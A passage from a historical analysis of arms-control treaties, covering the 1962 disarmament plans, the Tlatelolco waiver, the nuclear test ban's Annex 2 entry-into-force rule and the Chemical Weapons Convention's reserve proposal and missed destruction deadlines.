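In *The Politics of Disarmament* (1962), the political scientists John Spanier and Joseph Nogee offered a harsher explanation for the deadlock. In their view, each side filled its proposals with attractive measures and added at least one clause, which they called a "joker", that the other was bound to reject. The proposing government could then blame its rival for opposing disarmament, without any risk of having to carry out its own plan.

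Much in the two 1962 plans fits this account. The Soviet government knew that the United States would not give up its overseas bases within 15 months, and the American government knew from the talks of 1961 that the Soviet Union would not open its retained forces to inspection. Both governments also wrote for the public. The committee had agreed to meet in private, but *Pravda* printed the Soviet draft on 16 March, the day after it was submitted, and the American government published its outline as a pamphlet.

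The changes of that summer and autumn help show whether each government wanted a treaty, because one that only wanted the other side to refuse had little reason to make its plan more acceptable. The American amendment on arms production met a specific Soviet complaint within a week. The new transition rule also does not look like a clause meant to provoke a Soviet refusal, because it protected Moscow against being outvoted, which Moscow's own draft did not.

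The Soviet revisions went further. In July, Moscow adopted the American plan's 30 percent cut in conventional weapons for the first stage and raised the ceiling on troops to 1.9 million, halfway between its earlier figure and the American one. In September it proposed that both superpowers keep a small, agreed number of intercontinental and defensive missiles on their own territory until the end of the second stage. This reduced the danger from hidden missiles, since a state that hid them would still face retaliation. In April 1965 it extended the proposed period to the end of the third stage.

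But neither government gave up the demand that the other found hardest to accept. The Soviet first stage still closed every foreign base, and the United States still wanted to inspect the arms each side kept. Spanier and Nogee were right that these clauses made agreement very unlikely, but they are less convincing on why the governments included them. A government could easily have dropped a clause it had inserted only to provoke a refusal. The United States could not easily have defended Western Europe without its bases, and inspection would have shown how far the Soviet Union was behind in long-range missiles. Each government had strong military reasons for its position, even if it also took advantage of the other's refusal.

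### What governments agreed on instead

In her speech of 1 August, Myrdal had suggested a smaller step, urging the nuclear powers to first conclude a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and to go on preparing for a ban underground. Both sides had already offered to ban atmospheric tests without international inspection. President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, did so in September 1961, and the Soviet government followed that November with an offer that also covered tests in outer space and under water. The main obstacle to a full ban was underground testing, because the Western powers doubted that they could detect it from abroad.

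The United States and Britain submitted a draft along these lines later that month. The Soviet Union rejected it because underground tests would continue, but agreed to such a ban the following summer. The three governments signed the partial test ban in Moscow on 5 August 1963, and it entered into force on 10 October. It prohibits tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

The treaty has no stages, so no transition could be blocked. Only the three governments that had negotiated it had to join for it to take effect. France and China stayed outside and tested in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. To protect parties against such holdouts, the treaty lets them withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered their supreme interests. This let the treaty start at once, but left each party to decide for itself whether an outsider's tests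 justified leaving.

The negotiators also let states sign in Washington, London or Moscow, so that each government could sign where it was recognised. East Germany signed in Moscow and Taiwan in Washington.

Both disarmament plans had included a ban on nuclear tests in their first stage, and governments later agreed on other first-stage measures separately. In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their leaders, similar to a measure the Soviet Union had added to its draft in July 1962. In October 1963 the General Assembly called on all states to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, which both plans would have required from the start.

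## Waiting for every named state: the Tlatelolco and nuclear test ban treaties

The partial test ban of 1963 took effect once three governments had ratified it. Two later treaties on nuclear weapons required a long list of states to join before they took effect. The Treaty of Tlatelolco (1967), which bans nuclear weapons from Latin America and the Caribbean, allowed a state to waive this requirement and be bound before everyone on the list had joined. It has been in force since 1968 and now covers the whole region. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996), which bans all nuclear explosions, including those underground, has no waiver. It has 179 ratifications but has never entered into force.

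### Brazil's conditions and Mexico's waiver

Latin American governments began work on a nuclear-free zone after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. They soon disagreed about when the treaty should take effect. Mexico, whose diplomat Alfonso García Robles led the negotiations, wanted it to bind each state as soon as that state ratified. Brazil, with support from Argentina, wanted it to bind no state until the whole region had joined and the nuclear powers had promised to respect the zone. The negotiators wrote Brazil's conditions into the treaty but let each state waive them.

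The conditions are in Article 28 of the 1967 text and Article 29 of the amended version, which appears in OPANAL's *Treaty of Tlatelolco* (2002). OPANAL is the agency in Mexico City that the parties set up to run the treaty. Before the treaty could enter into force for everyone:

- every eligible state in the region that existed when the treaty opened for signature had to ratify it;
- every outside country with territories in the zone had to ratify Additional Protocol I, which bans nuclear weapons from those territories;
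- every power with nuclear weapons had to ratify Additional Protocol II, a promise to respect the zone and never to use or threaten nuclear weapons against the parties;
- the parties had to conclude safeguards agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that nobody diverts civilian nuclear material to weapons.

The requirement for safeguards agreements is a readiness condition. The rest are accession conditions, and they meant that any of six governments from outside the region could have kept a treaty among Latin American states from taking effect. The United States, Britain and France were nuclear powers with territories in the zone, the Netherlands had territories there, and the Soviet Union and China were nuclear powers.

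The drafters were more careful about the list of states within the region. Nine Caribbean and Central American countries that became independent after February 1967 could not hold up the treaty, because the list covered only states that already existed then. It also left out states that were not yet eligible to join. Atomic Archive's *Latin America Nuclear Free Zone Treaty (1967)* cites Belize and Guyana, which the parties did not invite because of old territorial disputes between their neighbours and Britain. The parties later amended the membership rule, and both countries joined in the 1990s.

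Under the waiver, a state attaches a declaration to its ratification, or sends one later, giving up the conditions "wholly or in part". The treaty binds it on the day it deposits the declaration if it gives up all of them, or once the remaining conditions are met if it gives up only some. A government that cared only about the promises of the nuclear powers could have waived every condition except the one on Protocol II. The treaty would then have bound it in January 1979, when the Soviet Union became the last of the five nuclear powers to ratify that protocol.

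A state could also revoke its waiver. It had to claim that its supreme interests were at stake, as it would to leave the treaty, but revoking the waiver took effect on the day it gave notice, while leaving took three months. If another state acquired nuclear weapons after the treaty was in force for the whole zone, the treaty would be suspended for any party that had never waived the condition on Protocol II and that asked for a suspension. This resembles the old general participation clause, except that the suspension would apply only to states that requested it.

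### How the treaty spread

Mexico ratified in September 1967 with a full waiver, and El Salvador did the same on 22 April 1968, which brought the treaty into force between the two. Nine more states followed within about a year, including Uruguay, Bolivia, Paraguay and Peru. All four border Brazil, and the treaty bound them even though it did not yet bind Brazil or Argentina. Barbados joined on 25 April 1969, bringing the total to the eleven states the treaty required before the parties could set up OPANAL. By the start of 1989, according to Atomic Archive, the treaty was in force for 23 states.

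Brazil ratified before El Salvador, and Chile ratified in 1974, but neither waived the conditions, so both could say they had ratified the treaty without being bound by it. Argentina signed in 1967 but did not ratify for 26 years. Cuba refused to sign, citing American hostility and the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay.

| State | Ratified | Bound from |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 20 September 1967 | 22 April 1968, with El Salvador |
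| Brazil | 29 January 1968 | 30 May 1994 |
| Chile | 9 October 1974 | 18 January 1994 |
| Argentina | 18 January 1994 | 18 January 1994 |
| Cuba | 23 October 2002 | 23 October 2002 |

The delay mattered most for Argentina and Brazil, the only countries in the region with large nuclear industries. Under military governments in the 1970s and 1980s, each worked on enriching uranium outside international safeguards and suspected the other of wanting a bomb. Both also read the treaty as allowing nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes such as digging canals, although a device built for that could be used as a weapon.

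The rivalry faded after civilians returned to power in Argentina in 1983 and Brazil in 1985. Their presidents began visiting each other's nuclear sites, and in 1990 President Collor of Brazil publicly closed a shaft that the military had dug for a nuclear test. In 1991 the two countries created a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear material and signed a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency.

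They then asked for changes to Tlatelolco itself, and in 1992 the parties amended the articles on inspection, partly to protect industrial secrets. Under the amended text, the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out special inspections, and OPANAL's council can only request them. Argentina ratified with a waiver on 18 January 1994, Chile declared its own waiver the same day, and Brazil followed in May. Cuba, the last state in the region to join, signed in 1995 and ratified in 2002. NTI's *Tlatelolco Treaty* lists 33 ratifications.

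The waiver did not end the rivalry between Argentina and Brazil. Most of the states that used it early had no nuclear programme, so they gave up little by being bound before their neighbours. Argentina and Brazil had more to give up, and they waited until they trusted each other.

But the waiver made it much easier for them to join once they did. By 1994 they could enter a working treaty whose members had already agreed to amend it for them. Without a waiver, France alone would have held up the treaty until August 1992, when it ratified Protocol I for its Caribbean territories and French Guiana. Cuba would then have held it up for another ten years. The condition on Protocol II might have become impossible to meet, because India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and a strict reading of "all powers possessing nuclear weapons" would include them.

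### The 44 states of Annex 2

Negotiations on a complete ban on nuclear tests began in 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which succeeded the Eighteen-Nation Committee and decides by consensus. Under Article XIV, the resulting treaty takes effect 180 days after all 44 states listed in its Annex 2 have ratified it, but no earlier than two years after it opened for signature, as NTI's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* explains.

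The governments that mattered most for a test ban were the five recognised nuclear powers and India, Pakistan and Israel, which had nuclear weapons or could soon build them. Naming only those eight would have singled out three governments that did not admit to having nuclear weapons, and seemed to give them a status close to that of the five. The negotiators therefore looked for a neutral criterion that would include all eight. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, they chose members of the Conference on Disarmament with nuclear power or research reactors. *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, a guide to the treaty from the Russian newspaper Kommersant, adds that the list used data from the International Atomic Energy Agency.

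The neutral criterion brought in 36 other countries, among them Algeria, Bangladesh, Colombia and Peru. Few people expected any of these to test a nuclear weapon, but each could prevent the treaty from entering into force. North Korea, which carried out its first test ten years later, was also on the list because it had a reactor.

Among the nuclear powers, Britain, Russia and China pressed hardest for this strict condition because they did not want to give up testing while India, Pakistan and Israel remained free to test. Pakistan refused to join unless India did, and Egypt wanted Israel included. The United States would have accepted a less demanding rule but did not insist on one.

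India objected that the treaty contained no timetable for the nuclear powers to eliminate their weapons, a commitment it had asked them to make. It also argued that the ban favoured states with long experience of testing, which could go on improving their weapons with computers and laboratory experiments. India had announced in June 1996 that it would not sign, and it considered Article XIV a breach of its sovereignty because the article made the treaty depend on a state that had refused to join.

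India had already tried to get off the list of required states. The chairman's draft of May 1996 listed the states that were to host parts of the treaty's monitoring network, so India withdrew its stations from the network. The negotiators then switched to the rule based on reactors, which put India back on the list.

India blocked consensus in Geneva that August. Australia took the draft to the General Assembly, where a majority was enough, and on 10 September the Assembly adopted it by 158 votes to 3. The text was identical to the one from Geneva, according to the UN disarmament office's *History of the Treaty*. India could no longer block the text, but it could still block entry into force because it was listed in Annex 2. In May 1998 India tested nuclear weapons, and Pakistan did so two weeks later.

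Article XIV provides for conferences of the states that have ratified, which other signatories may attend as observers. The fourteenth took place in New York in September 2025. The ratifying states can agree on ways to encourage the missing governments to ratify, but they cannot shorten the list of required states or bring the treaty into force without every state on it. They also cannot use the treaty's amendment procedure, because only states parties can use it, and there are none until the treaty is in force. Even then, NTI notes, one negative vote would defeat an amendment.

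### Who is still missing

The test ban treaty had 188 signatures and 179 ratifications as of 7 July 2026, according to the treaty organisation's *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation* (CTBTO, 2026). Of the 44 states in Annex 2, 35 have ratified. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but have no ratification in effect. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed.

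The ratification dates in CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) show that the total number of ratifications is a poor measure of progress towards entry into force. The last Annex 2 state to ratify was Indonesia, in February 2012. Twelve more countries have ratified since the end of 2019, including Cuba, Sri Lanka, Papua New Guinea and Tonga, but none of them is in Annex 2, so their ratifications have not brought the treaty closer to taking effect.

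Most of the states still keeping the test ban treaty from taking effect have nuclear weapons. Of the nine nuclear-armed states, only Britain and France have ratified the treaty and not withdrawn. Both ratified it on the same day in April 1998.

| State | Last nuclear test | Position on the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1990, as the Soviet Union | Ratified 2000, withdrew ratification 2023 |
| Britain | 1991 | Ratified 1998 |
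| United States | 1992 | Signed 1996 |
| France | 1996 | Ratified 1998 |
| China | 1996 | Signed 1996 |
| India | 1998 | Not signed |
| Pakistan | 1998 | Not signed |
| North Korea | 2017 | Not signed |
| Israel | None confirmed | Signed 1996 |

President Clinton asked the United States Senate to approve the test ban treaty in 1999. The Senate voted 51 to 48 against it, when approval required two-thirds in favour (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2021). Several other governments have used this as a reason to wait. In an article from the Obama years, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that American ratification could bring in others, but that China and India had no excuse for waiting. Pakistan is waiting for India. Under an accession condition without a waiver, a government loses very little by making such excuses, because ratifying first would not bring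 the treaty into force anyway.

Russia revoked its ratification of the test ban treaty in November 2023, less than a month after President Putin had raised the idea. Sputnik's *Amenaza directa a la moratoria* (2026), a report from a Russian state news agency, quotes the foreign ministry as saying that this restored the balance with the United States after more than twenty years of waiting. Russia remains a signatory. Leaving would have been somewhat harder if the treaty had been in force. Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the comprehensive test ban treaty ctbt* (2026) explains that a party must give six months' notice to withdraw and state which extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Russia's wish for the same legal status as the United States would have been a weak reason under that rule.

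### Threats to resume testing

At the end of October 2025, President Trump announced that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. In the podcast *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, arms control specialists Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out that the Department of Energy is responsible for testing warheads. Some people took the order to mean nuclear explosions and others missile flights. Statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not settle the question.

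In his reply on 5 November, Putin promised to keep to the treaty but said Russia would have to respond if the United States or another signatory tested (Shorouk News, *موسكو تتوعد بإجراءات مضادة مناسبة في حال إقدام واشنطن على إجراء تجارب*). Trump accused Russia and China of secret tests, which both denied (The Korea Times, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026). American specialists saw little to gain from a return to testing and predicted that other countries would follow, using the chance to catch up with American knowledge of nuclear weapons (Losey, *Experts*, 2025).

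At a General Assembly meeting on 31 August 2026, the United Nations disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned that even considering a test was dangerous. On 24 September, the treaty's thirtieth anniversary, the Russian foreign ministry called Trump's order a direct threat to the moratorium, though its complaint was about preparations, not an American explosion.

### What works without entry into force

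In November 1996, without waiting for the treaty to take effect, the signatories set up a Preparatory Commission, usually called the CTBTO after the future organisation. It had 325 staff at the end of 2025 and a budget of about $139 million for that year. The treaty requires a verification system to be working on the day the treaty enters into force, so the commission has spent almost thirty years building one.

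Most of the money goes to a worldwide network that monitors for signs of a nuclear explosion. Seismometers record vibrations in the ground, underwater microphones and infrasound detectors record sound in the oceans and the air, and other stations collect radioactive particles and gases. By July 2026, 307 of the planned 337 stations and laboratories had passed their technical checks. The network detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017.

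Several of the governments that have kept the treaty from entering into force help to run the network. China completed another infrasound station in 2025. Russia hosts 32 facilities and continued to send data after withdrawing its ratification, the organisation's head, Robert Floyd, told Chernenko in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*. In return, every signatory has access to the data, whether or not it has ratified.

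This cooperation is still partly voluntary. Signatories had paid only about 84 percent of their 2025 dues by the end of the year, compared with roughly 94 percent a year earlier. Only 50 of the 89 host countries have signed agreements that regulate how the commission works on their territory.

The moratoria have also lasted without a treaty in force. The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1990 and the United States in 1992, and Russia says it still observes the Soviet pledge. Floyd counts fewer than 12 tests in the past three decades, out of more than 2,000 since 1945. The treaty probably helped by making a test look like a breach of an international standard, but it was not the only cause. The Soviet and American halts began before the negotiations did, and both countries had already learned a great deal from hundreds of explosions. A moratorium is also easy to end, since a government can drop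 its pledge without notice.

On-site inspections cannot begin until the test ban treaty enters into force. Seismometers can locate a tremor and measure its strength, but they cannot always distinguish a small nuclear explosion from a chemical one or an earthquake. A very small test in a deep cavity might go undetected. Under the treaty, any party could request an inspection of the area, which would need the approval of at least 30 of the 51 members of an executive council. Neither the council nor the right to inspect exists yet, so the American accusations of 2025 led only to denials.

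The commission trains for inspections anyway. In 2026 it held its first large exercise since 2014, in Namibia, with about 250 experts from more than 60 countries. One group played the inspectors and another played the government under suspicion. Russian experts took part, although Russia has no treaty duty to admit a real inspection team.

### Would a waiver have helped the test ban?

A waiver like the one in the Tlatelolco treaty would probably have brought the test ban into force within a few years, but without most of the states whose tests it was meant to prevent.

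The non-nuclear states could have used it without giving up much, because almost all of them had already promised not to acquire nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Britain and France might well have followed, since neither was planning another test. France had closed its test site in the Pacific, and Britain, which had relied on the American site in Nevada, had none of its own.

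The United States and China could have used a waiver only after ratifying the test ban treaty. The US Senate rejected the treaty over doubts that the country could maintain its weapons without testing and detect cheating by others, and a waiver would not have resolved either doubt. India, Pakistan and North Korea would also have stayed outside the treaty.

Russia is the hardest case to judge because it ratified the treaty in 2000. But its ratification imposed no binding ban while the United States stayed out, and its later conduct suggests that it would not have accepted a ban without the United States. In 2019, Hiroshima for Global Peace's *CTBT* reports, Russia opposed provisional application, under which states carry out a treaty before it enters into force. Provisional application would have had much the same effect as a waiver. Four years later, Russia withdrew its ratification because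 the United States had never ratified, objecting to the imbalance even though the treaty was not yet in force.

Such a treaty would have done little for inspection. Inspectors could have entered only the countries that were bound, so they could have searched a suspicious site in France but not one in Russia, China or the United States. The main benefits would have been legal. The ban would have bound Britain and France, and they would have had to follow a withdrawal procedure to leave. The parties could also have amended the treaty to meet a holdout's objections, as the Tlatelolco parties did for Argentina and Brazil.

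Early entry into force might also have hurt the monitoring network. Russia, China and the United States now take part in the Preparatory Commission as signatories, with the same rights as states that have ratified. Once the treaty was in force, an organisation of states parties would have replaced the commission, and the three would have had no vote in it. They might have objected to paying for an organisation they could not help run, or stopped sending it data from their stations. The drafters could have prevented this by giving signatories a continuing role in the network, which the Tlatelolco clause alone would not have done.

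It is also uncertain whether the negotiators of 1996 could have agreed on a waiver. A waiver would not have reduced the legal rights of Britain, Russia or China, because each could have declined to use it. But other governments would have asked them every year why they were still waiting for India. Brazil accepted a similar clause in 1967 and tolerated such questions for 26 years.

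## The chemical weapons treaty: the two percent reserve and the missed deadlines

In 1989 the United States proposed a chemical weapons treaty under which countries that had not joined could delay only the last step, rather than the whole treaty as in the nuclear test ban. The parties would destroy nearly all their chemical weapons, and the United States would keep two percent of its stock until every country able to make such weapons had joined. The United States dropped the idea in 1991. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which governments began signing in January 1993, needed 65 ratifications to enter into force and did not require any more countries to join after that. The trouble came in finishing the destruction, as Russia and the United States, which owned most of the world's chemical weapons, both missed the last deadline the treaty allowed.

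### The offer of September 1989

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans the use of poison gas in war but not its manufacture or storage. More than 40 states had joined it while reserving the right to retaliate with gas, as Bernauer notes in *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (1990), a guide to the Conference on Disarmament's talks on a complete ban. By 1989 the delegations agreed that owners of chemical weapons should destroy them within ten years, but they did not agree on the order of destruction.

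Only the Soviet Union and the United States admitted to having chemical weapons. The Soviet Union had declared about 50,000 agent tons, the weight of the chemicals without the shells and bombs that hold them. Bernauer puts the American stock at about 30,000 agent tons.

On 25 September 1989, President Bush told the UN General Assembly that the United States would destroy 98 percent of its chemical weapons in the first eight years of a treaty, "provided the Soviet Union joins the ban". It would destroy all of them within ten years, "once all nations capable of building chemical weapons sign that total ban treaty" (transcript, George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1989). He also offered to cut the American stock by more than 80 percent before a treaty if the Soviet Union came down to the same level.

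It would have been easy to tell whether the Soviet Union had joined, but the condition for the last two percent was much vaguer. Bush said that more than 20 countries had chemical weapons or could make them, but he did not list them. Since many ordinary chemical plants can be adapted to make weapons, different observers could reach different totals. Bernauer asked how negotiators would define a capable state, and whether they could write such a "pause" into the treaty. The American outline of 1962 was similarly vague in its use of the words "militarily significant".

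The word "sign" also made the test weak, because a literal reading would have counted Israel, which signed the Convention in 1993 but has never ratified it.

The offer required less of Washington than it seemed to. Congress had already ordered the army to destroy its older chemical weapons by 1997, as the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Offers Cut in Chemical Arms* pointed out. The United States was also producing new "binary" weapons, in which two less dangerous chemicals mix to form a nerve agent after firing, and planned to replace about a fifth of its stock with them. *Chemical Charades*, a commentary in The Christian Science Monitor, accused Bush of confusing drama with substance.

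The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, replied at the United Nations the next day. He welcomed the cuts but wanted both countries to stop production at once and give up the use of chemical weapons in all circumstances. He did not accept the condition on the last two percent. American officials answered that if the two countries destroyed everything before a treaty was in force, other states would have less reason to join one.

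### The conference planned for the eighth year

Bush and Gorbachev reached a compromise at their Washington summit on 1 June 1990. Under the agreement, reprinted in the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (1990), both countries would stop producing chemical weapons and begin destroying them by the end of 1992. Each would destroy half its stock by the end of 1999 and have no more than 5,000 agent tons by the end of 2002. Once a worldwide treaty was in force, each would have eight years to reduce its stock to 500 tons.

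The two governments also promised to propose that all the treaty's parties hold a conference at the end of the eighth year. The parties would decide whether participation was "sufficient for proceeding to the total elimination" of the remaining stocks over the next two years.

Moving to the next stage would require a majority vote of the parties present. That majority would have to include every state present that had publicly declared before the end of 1991 that it possessed chemical weapons, had signed the treaty within 30 days of its opening, and had become a party within a year of its entry into force. At the time, only the United States and the Soviet Union had made such a declaration, so each could expect a veto. Any other state with chemical weapons could gain a veto by declaring them in time, but a state that had never had any could not.

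This was more flexible than the condition in Bush's speech. If North Korea had been the only capable state outside the treaty, the conference could have judged participation sufficient and gone ahead. But the United States could have withheld its vote because of North Korea, and nobody could have overruled it. The agreement set no date for a second vote, so after a failed conference the two countries could have kept their 500 tons indefinitely.

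A West German and Italian proposal had also included a conference after the fifth year, partway through destruction. Its members could have reviewed progress but not changed the timetable or postponed the end of destruction.

The White House (1990) presented the bilateral agreement as a way to speed up the worldwide treaty. The agreement itself never entered into force.

### The case for a reserve and the case against it

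Supporters of the reserve worried that a country might refuse to join the treaty and then use gas. If every party had destroyed its stock, none could retaliate in kind. A small reserve was supposed to deter such an attack, as The Christian Science Monitor's *International Chemical-Arms Ban Draws Closer* explained. The American delegation also saw the reserve as a way to bring in other states, because governments that wanted the two largest owners to give up their last weapons would have to join and persuade their neighbours to join too.

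The deterrence argument depended on the size of the reserve. The Los Angeles Times (1990) cited a French study that put the smallest militarily significant stock at 1,000 tons, twice what each country would have kept. Modern binary weapons might have made up some of the difference, but American forces could also retaliate against a chemical attack with bombers, missiles and nuclear weapons, and 500 tons of gas added little to those.

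The argument about pressure was weaker still. If the United States waited for everyone to join before it finished disarming, a reluctant government could promise to join once the United States had finished. Arab governments were already linking chemical disarmament to Israel's nuclear weapons, and the reserve would have given them another reason to wait.

It would also have let the two countries with the most chemical weapons legally keep some while requiring everyone else to have none. Developing countries feared a treaty with one rule for states that already had the weapons and another for the rest. France had met similar resistance in 1987, when it proposed letting any party hold a "security stock" of 1,000 to 2,000 tons until the last two years of destruction. Other delegations objected that this would legalise a build-up and help chemical weapons to spread, and France withdrew the plan.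 Unlike the French stock, which had an end date, the American reserve might have lasted for as long as one capable country stayed out.

### Why Washington gave it up

Bush abandoned the reserve on 13 May 1991. In a statement that day, he committed the United States "unconditionally" to destroying all its chemical weapons within ten years of the treaty's entry into force (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1991). He also renounced their use for any reason, including retaliation, from the day the treaty took effect.

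*U.S. Offers to Renounce Use of Chemical Arms* (Los Angeles Times, 1991) quotes an official who had helped prepare the new policy as saying that the two percent proposal had been "widely unpopular" in Geneva. Only the Soviet Union had endorsed it, and the talks had stalled. The Gulf War, which had ended that February, made a ban more urgent because American troops had expected to face Iraqi gas. It also weakened the case for a reserve, since many observers concluded that conventional weapons were enough against an enemy with chemical ones.

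Bush still wanted to put pressure on states that stayed out, so he proposed instead that parties refuse to trade with them in materials for chemical weapons. This had a clear advantage over the reserve because it would penalize holdouts while the parties carried on disarming.

The change removed one obstacle but left others. *Arms Control* (1991), a September report by the GAO, the American government's audit office, listed two remaining problems: how to inspect suspicious sites at short notice, and how to get all the capable states to ratify. The negotiators settled the inspection problem with a compromise under which the inspected state must admit the team but may cover up equipment unrelated to the treaty. They relied on persuasion and the trade limits to get states to ratify. The text was ready on 7 August 1992, according to the *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on the Chemical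 Weapons Convention* (1992). That was fifteen months after Bush's announcement.

### Sixty-five ratifications and a trade barrier

The negotiators made the Convention's entry into force depend on the number of ratifications, rather than ratification by particular states. It would take effect 180 days after the sixty-fifth ratification, but no earlier than two years after it opened for signature. According to Reaching Critical Will, Hungary was the sixty-fifth state to ratify, and the Convention entered into force on 29 April 1997.

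Neither the United States nor Russia, the two largest owners of chemical weapons, had ratified the treaty when Hungary did. The treaty could have taken effect without them, leaving its parties to inspect one another while most of the world's chemical weapons remained outside it. But the fixed start date also put pressure on the United States. If it did not join by then, it would have no seat on the first governing council, and the treaty's trade limits would apply to American companies. American chemical manufacturers lobbied for ratification partly for this reason. The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April, five days before the deadline, and Russia ratified in November.

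The trade limits depend on how dangerous a chemical is:

- Parties may not sell or give warfare agents such as sarin and mustard gas to non-parties at all.
- Since April 2000, they have also been barred from trading with non-parties in a second group, which includes thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both ink and mustard gas.
- For chemicals that industry uses in large amounts, such as phosgene, parties may sell to a non-party if its government certifies that they are for peaceful use.

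These limits made staying out inconvenient, but they were probably not enough to persuade a government to join if it saw chemical weapons as important to its security. The parties therefore also campaigned for new members. In 2003 they adopted a plan to appoint contact officers and set membership targets, according to an American diplomatic cable on the news site Scoop. The treaty had 87 parties when it entered into force and 193 by 2022.

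### Four deadlines and the right to more time

Each state with chemical weapons had to destroy its most dangerous ones in four steps. The deadlines were set from the date the Convention entered into force, so a state that joined late got no extra time. Libya joined in 2004 and had about three years left to finish.

| Deadline | Years after entry into force | Minimum share destroyed |
|---|---|---|
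| April 2000 | 3 | 1% |
| April 2002 | 5 | 20% |
| April 2004 | 7 | 45% |
| April 2007 | 10 | 100% |

A party could adjust the first three targets in two ways. Within 120 days of the Convention's entry into force, it could propose different percentages because of exceptional circumstances beyond its control, under the rules in *Order of destruction*. Later, at least 180 days before a deadline, it could ask for an extension, explaining the delay and how it would meet the next target. An extension did not change the next target, so a party given more time for the 20 percent step still had to reach 45 percent in 2004.

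To extend the final deadline, a party had to apply by April 2006. It had to state how much time it wanted and why, and submit a detailed plan for the remaining work. The request went to the Executive Council, a body of 41 elected parties, which made a recommendation to the Conference of all the parties. The Conference decided by a two-thirds vote if it could not reach consensus, so no single state had a veto.

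An extension could last no longer than necessary and could not run past 29 April 2012, fifteen years after the Convention took effect. The Executive Council could attach conditions, such as extra inspections or specific steps to fix the problem. The late party also had to report on its progress every 90 days.

### What happened in 2007 and 2012

None of the six countries that had declared stocks by 2007 finished by the original deadline. The United Nations Office at Geneva reported in August 2007 that five had extensions. Albania, the sixth, had finished a few weeks before the report, about ten weeks after its deadline. India had destroyed 84 percent of its stock, the United States 46 percent and Russia 22 percent. Three years after the 45 percent deadline, the United States had only just reached that level and Russia was less than halfway there.

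Russia and the United States missed their deadlines mostly because of money and local politics. Russia had no working destruction plant when it ratified and relied heavily on foreign aid to build its plants. In the United States, people living near the depots objected to the army's plan to burn the weapons. Opposition was especially strong in Kentucky, as The Christian Science Monitor reported in 1991, when the army still expected to finish by 1999. Congress later made the army develop other methods for the depots in Kentucky and Colorado, which took many more years.

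By 2008 diplomats could see that the 2012 deadline might be missed. Arms Control Association's *The 2008 Chemical Weapons Convention Review Conference* (2008) reports that Donald Mahley, an American official, suggested that a working group prepare options for a possible breach. Rogelio Pfirter, who led the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the Convention's inspectorate, proposed a special meeting close to the deadline. According to the Arms Control Association, he did not think Russia and the United States lacked political commitment.

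Russia, the United States and Libya missed the 29 April 2012 deadline. The United States had destroyed about 90 percent of its stock and Russia about 62 percent. Libya had joined with a small stock, but nine years later it had destroyed barely half its mustard gas and 40 percent of its ingredients for chemical weapons, according to a report cited by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The 2011 civil war had interrupted the work.

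The treaty allowed no further extension, and the parties did not amend it to add one. In December 2011 the Conference had decided how to handle the coming breach. The three countries were to finish destroying their weapons as soon as possible, set their own planned completion dates and report regularly, with inspectors still present. The decision imposed no penalty and did not declare any of them in violation. It passed by 101 votes to one. Iran, whose soldiers and civilians Iraq had attacked with gas in the 1980s, voted against it because it wanted the United States held responsible for the breach.

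Russia announced on 27 September 2017 that it had finished destroying its declared chemical weapons. The United States followed on 7 July 2023, when workers in Kentucky destroyed its last declared chemical weapon, a rocket filled with sarin. That was 16 years after the original deadline and 11 years after the extended one. Libya's last chemicals had gone to Germany in 2016 for destruction.

The American delay was embarrassing because the United States had demanded strict compliance from others, and the lack of penalties weakened the deadline. But the lenient response worked, in that both large owners stayed in the treaty and destroyed everything they had declared. There is little sign that either delayed to keep a military advantage. Declaring a violation might have satisfied Iran, but it would not have sped up the construction of destruction plants.

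### States outside and parties that cheated

By 2022 every member of the United Nations except Egypt, North Korea, South Sudan and Israel was a party to the chemical weapons treaty. North Korea probably has a large chemical arsenal. Egypt has refused to join as long as Israel stays outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

If the United States had kept its 1989 condition, it could have cited Egypt and North Korea as grounds for keeping the last two percent to this day. A conference in the eighth year would have met in 2005, when Syria and Iraq were also outside the treaty. It would have had little to decide, because destruction had gone so slowly that the United States and Russia both still held far more than the planned reserve of 500 tons. Even in 2012, the United States had about 2,800 tons and Russia about 15,000.

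Membership has not guaranteed compliance. Libya's government hid some of its chemical weapons, which were discovered only after it fell in 2011. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to bomb the country in response. It gave up about 1,300 tons of chemicals, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin and chlorine in attacks in 2017 and 2018. The other parties suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021.

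Western governments blame Russia for using Novichok nerve agents to poison the former spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018 and the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. In 2024 the United States also accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent, against Ukrainian troops. Russia denies all of this.

An accession condition would not have detected these cases, because it depends only on whether a state has joined. Syria would have met the condition when it joined in 2013.

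### Who waits when one state is late

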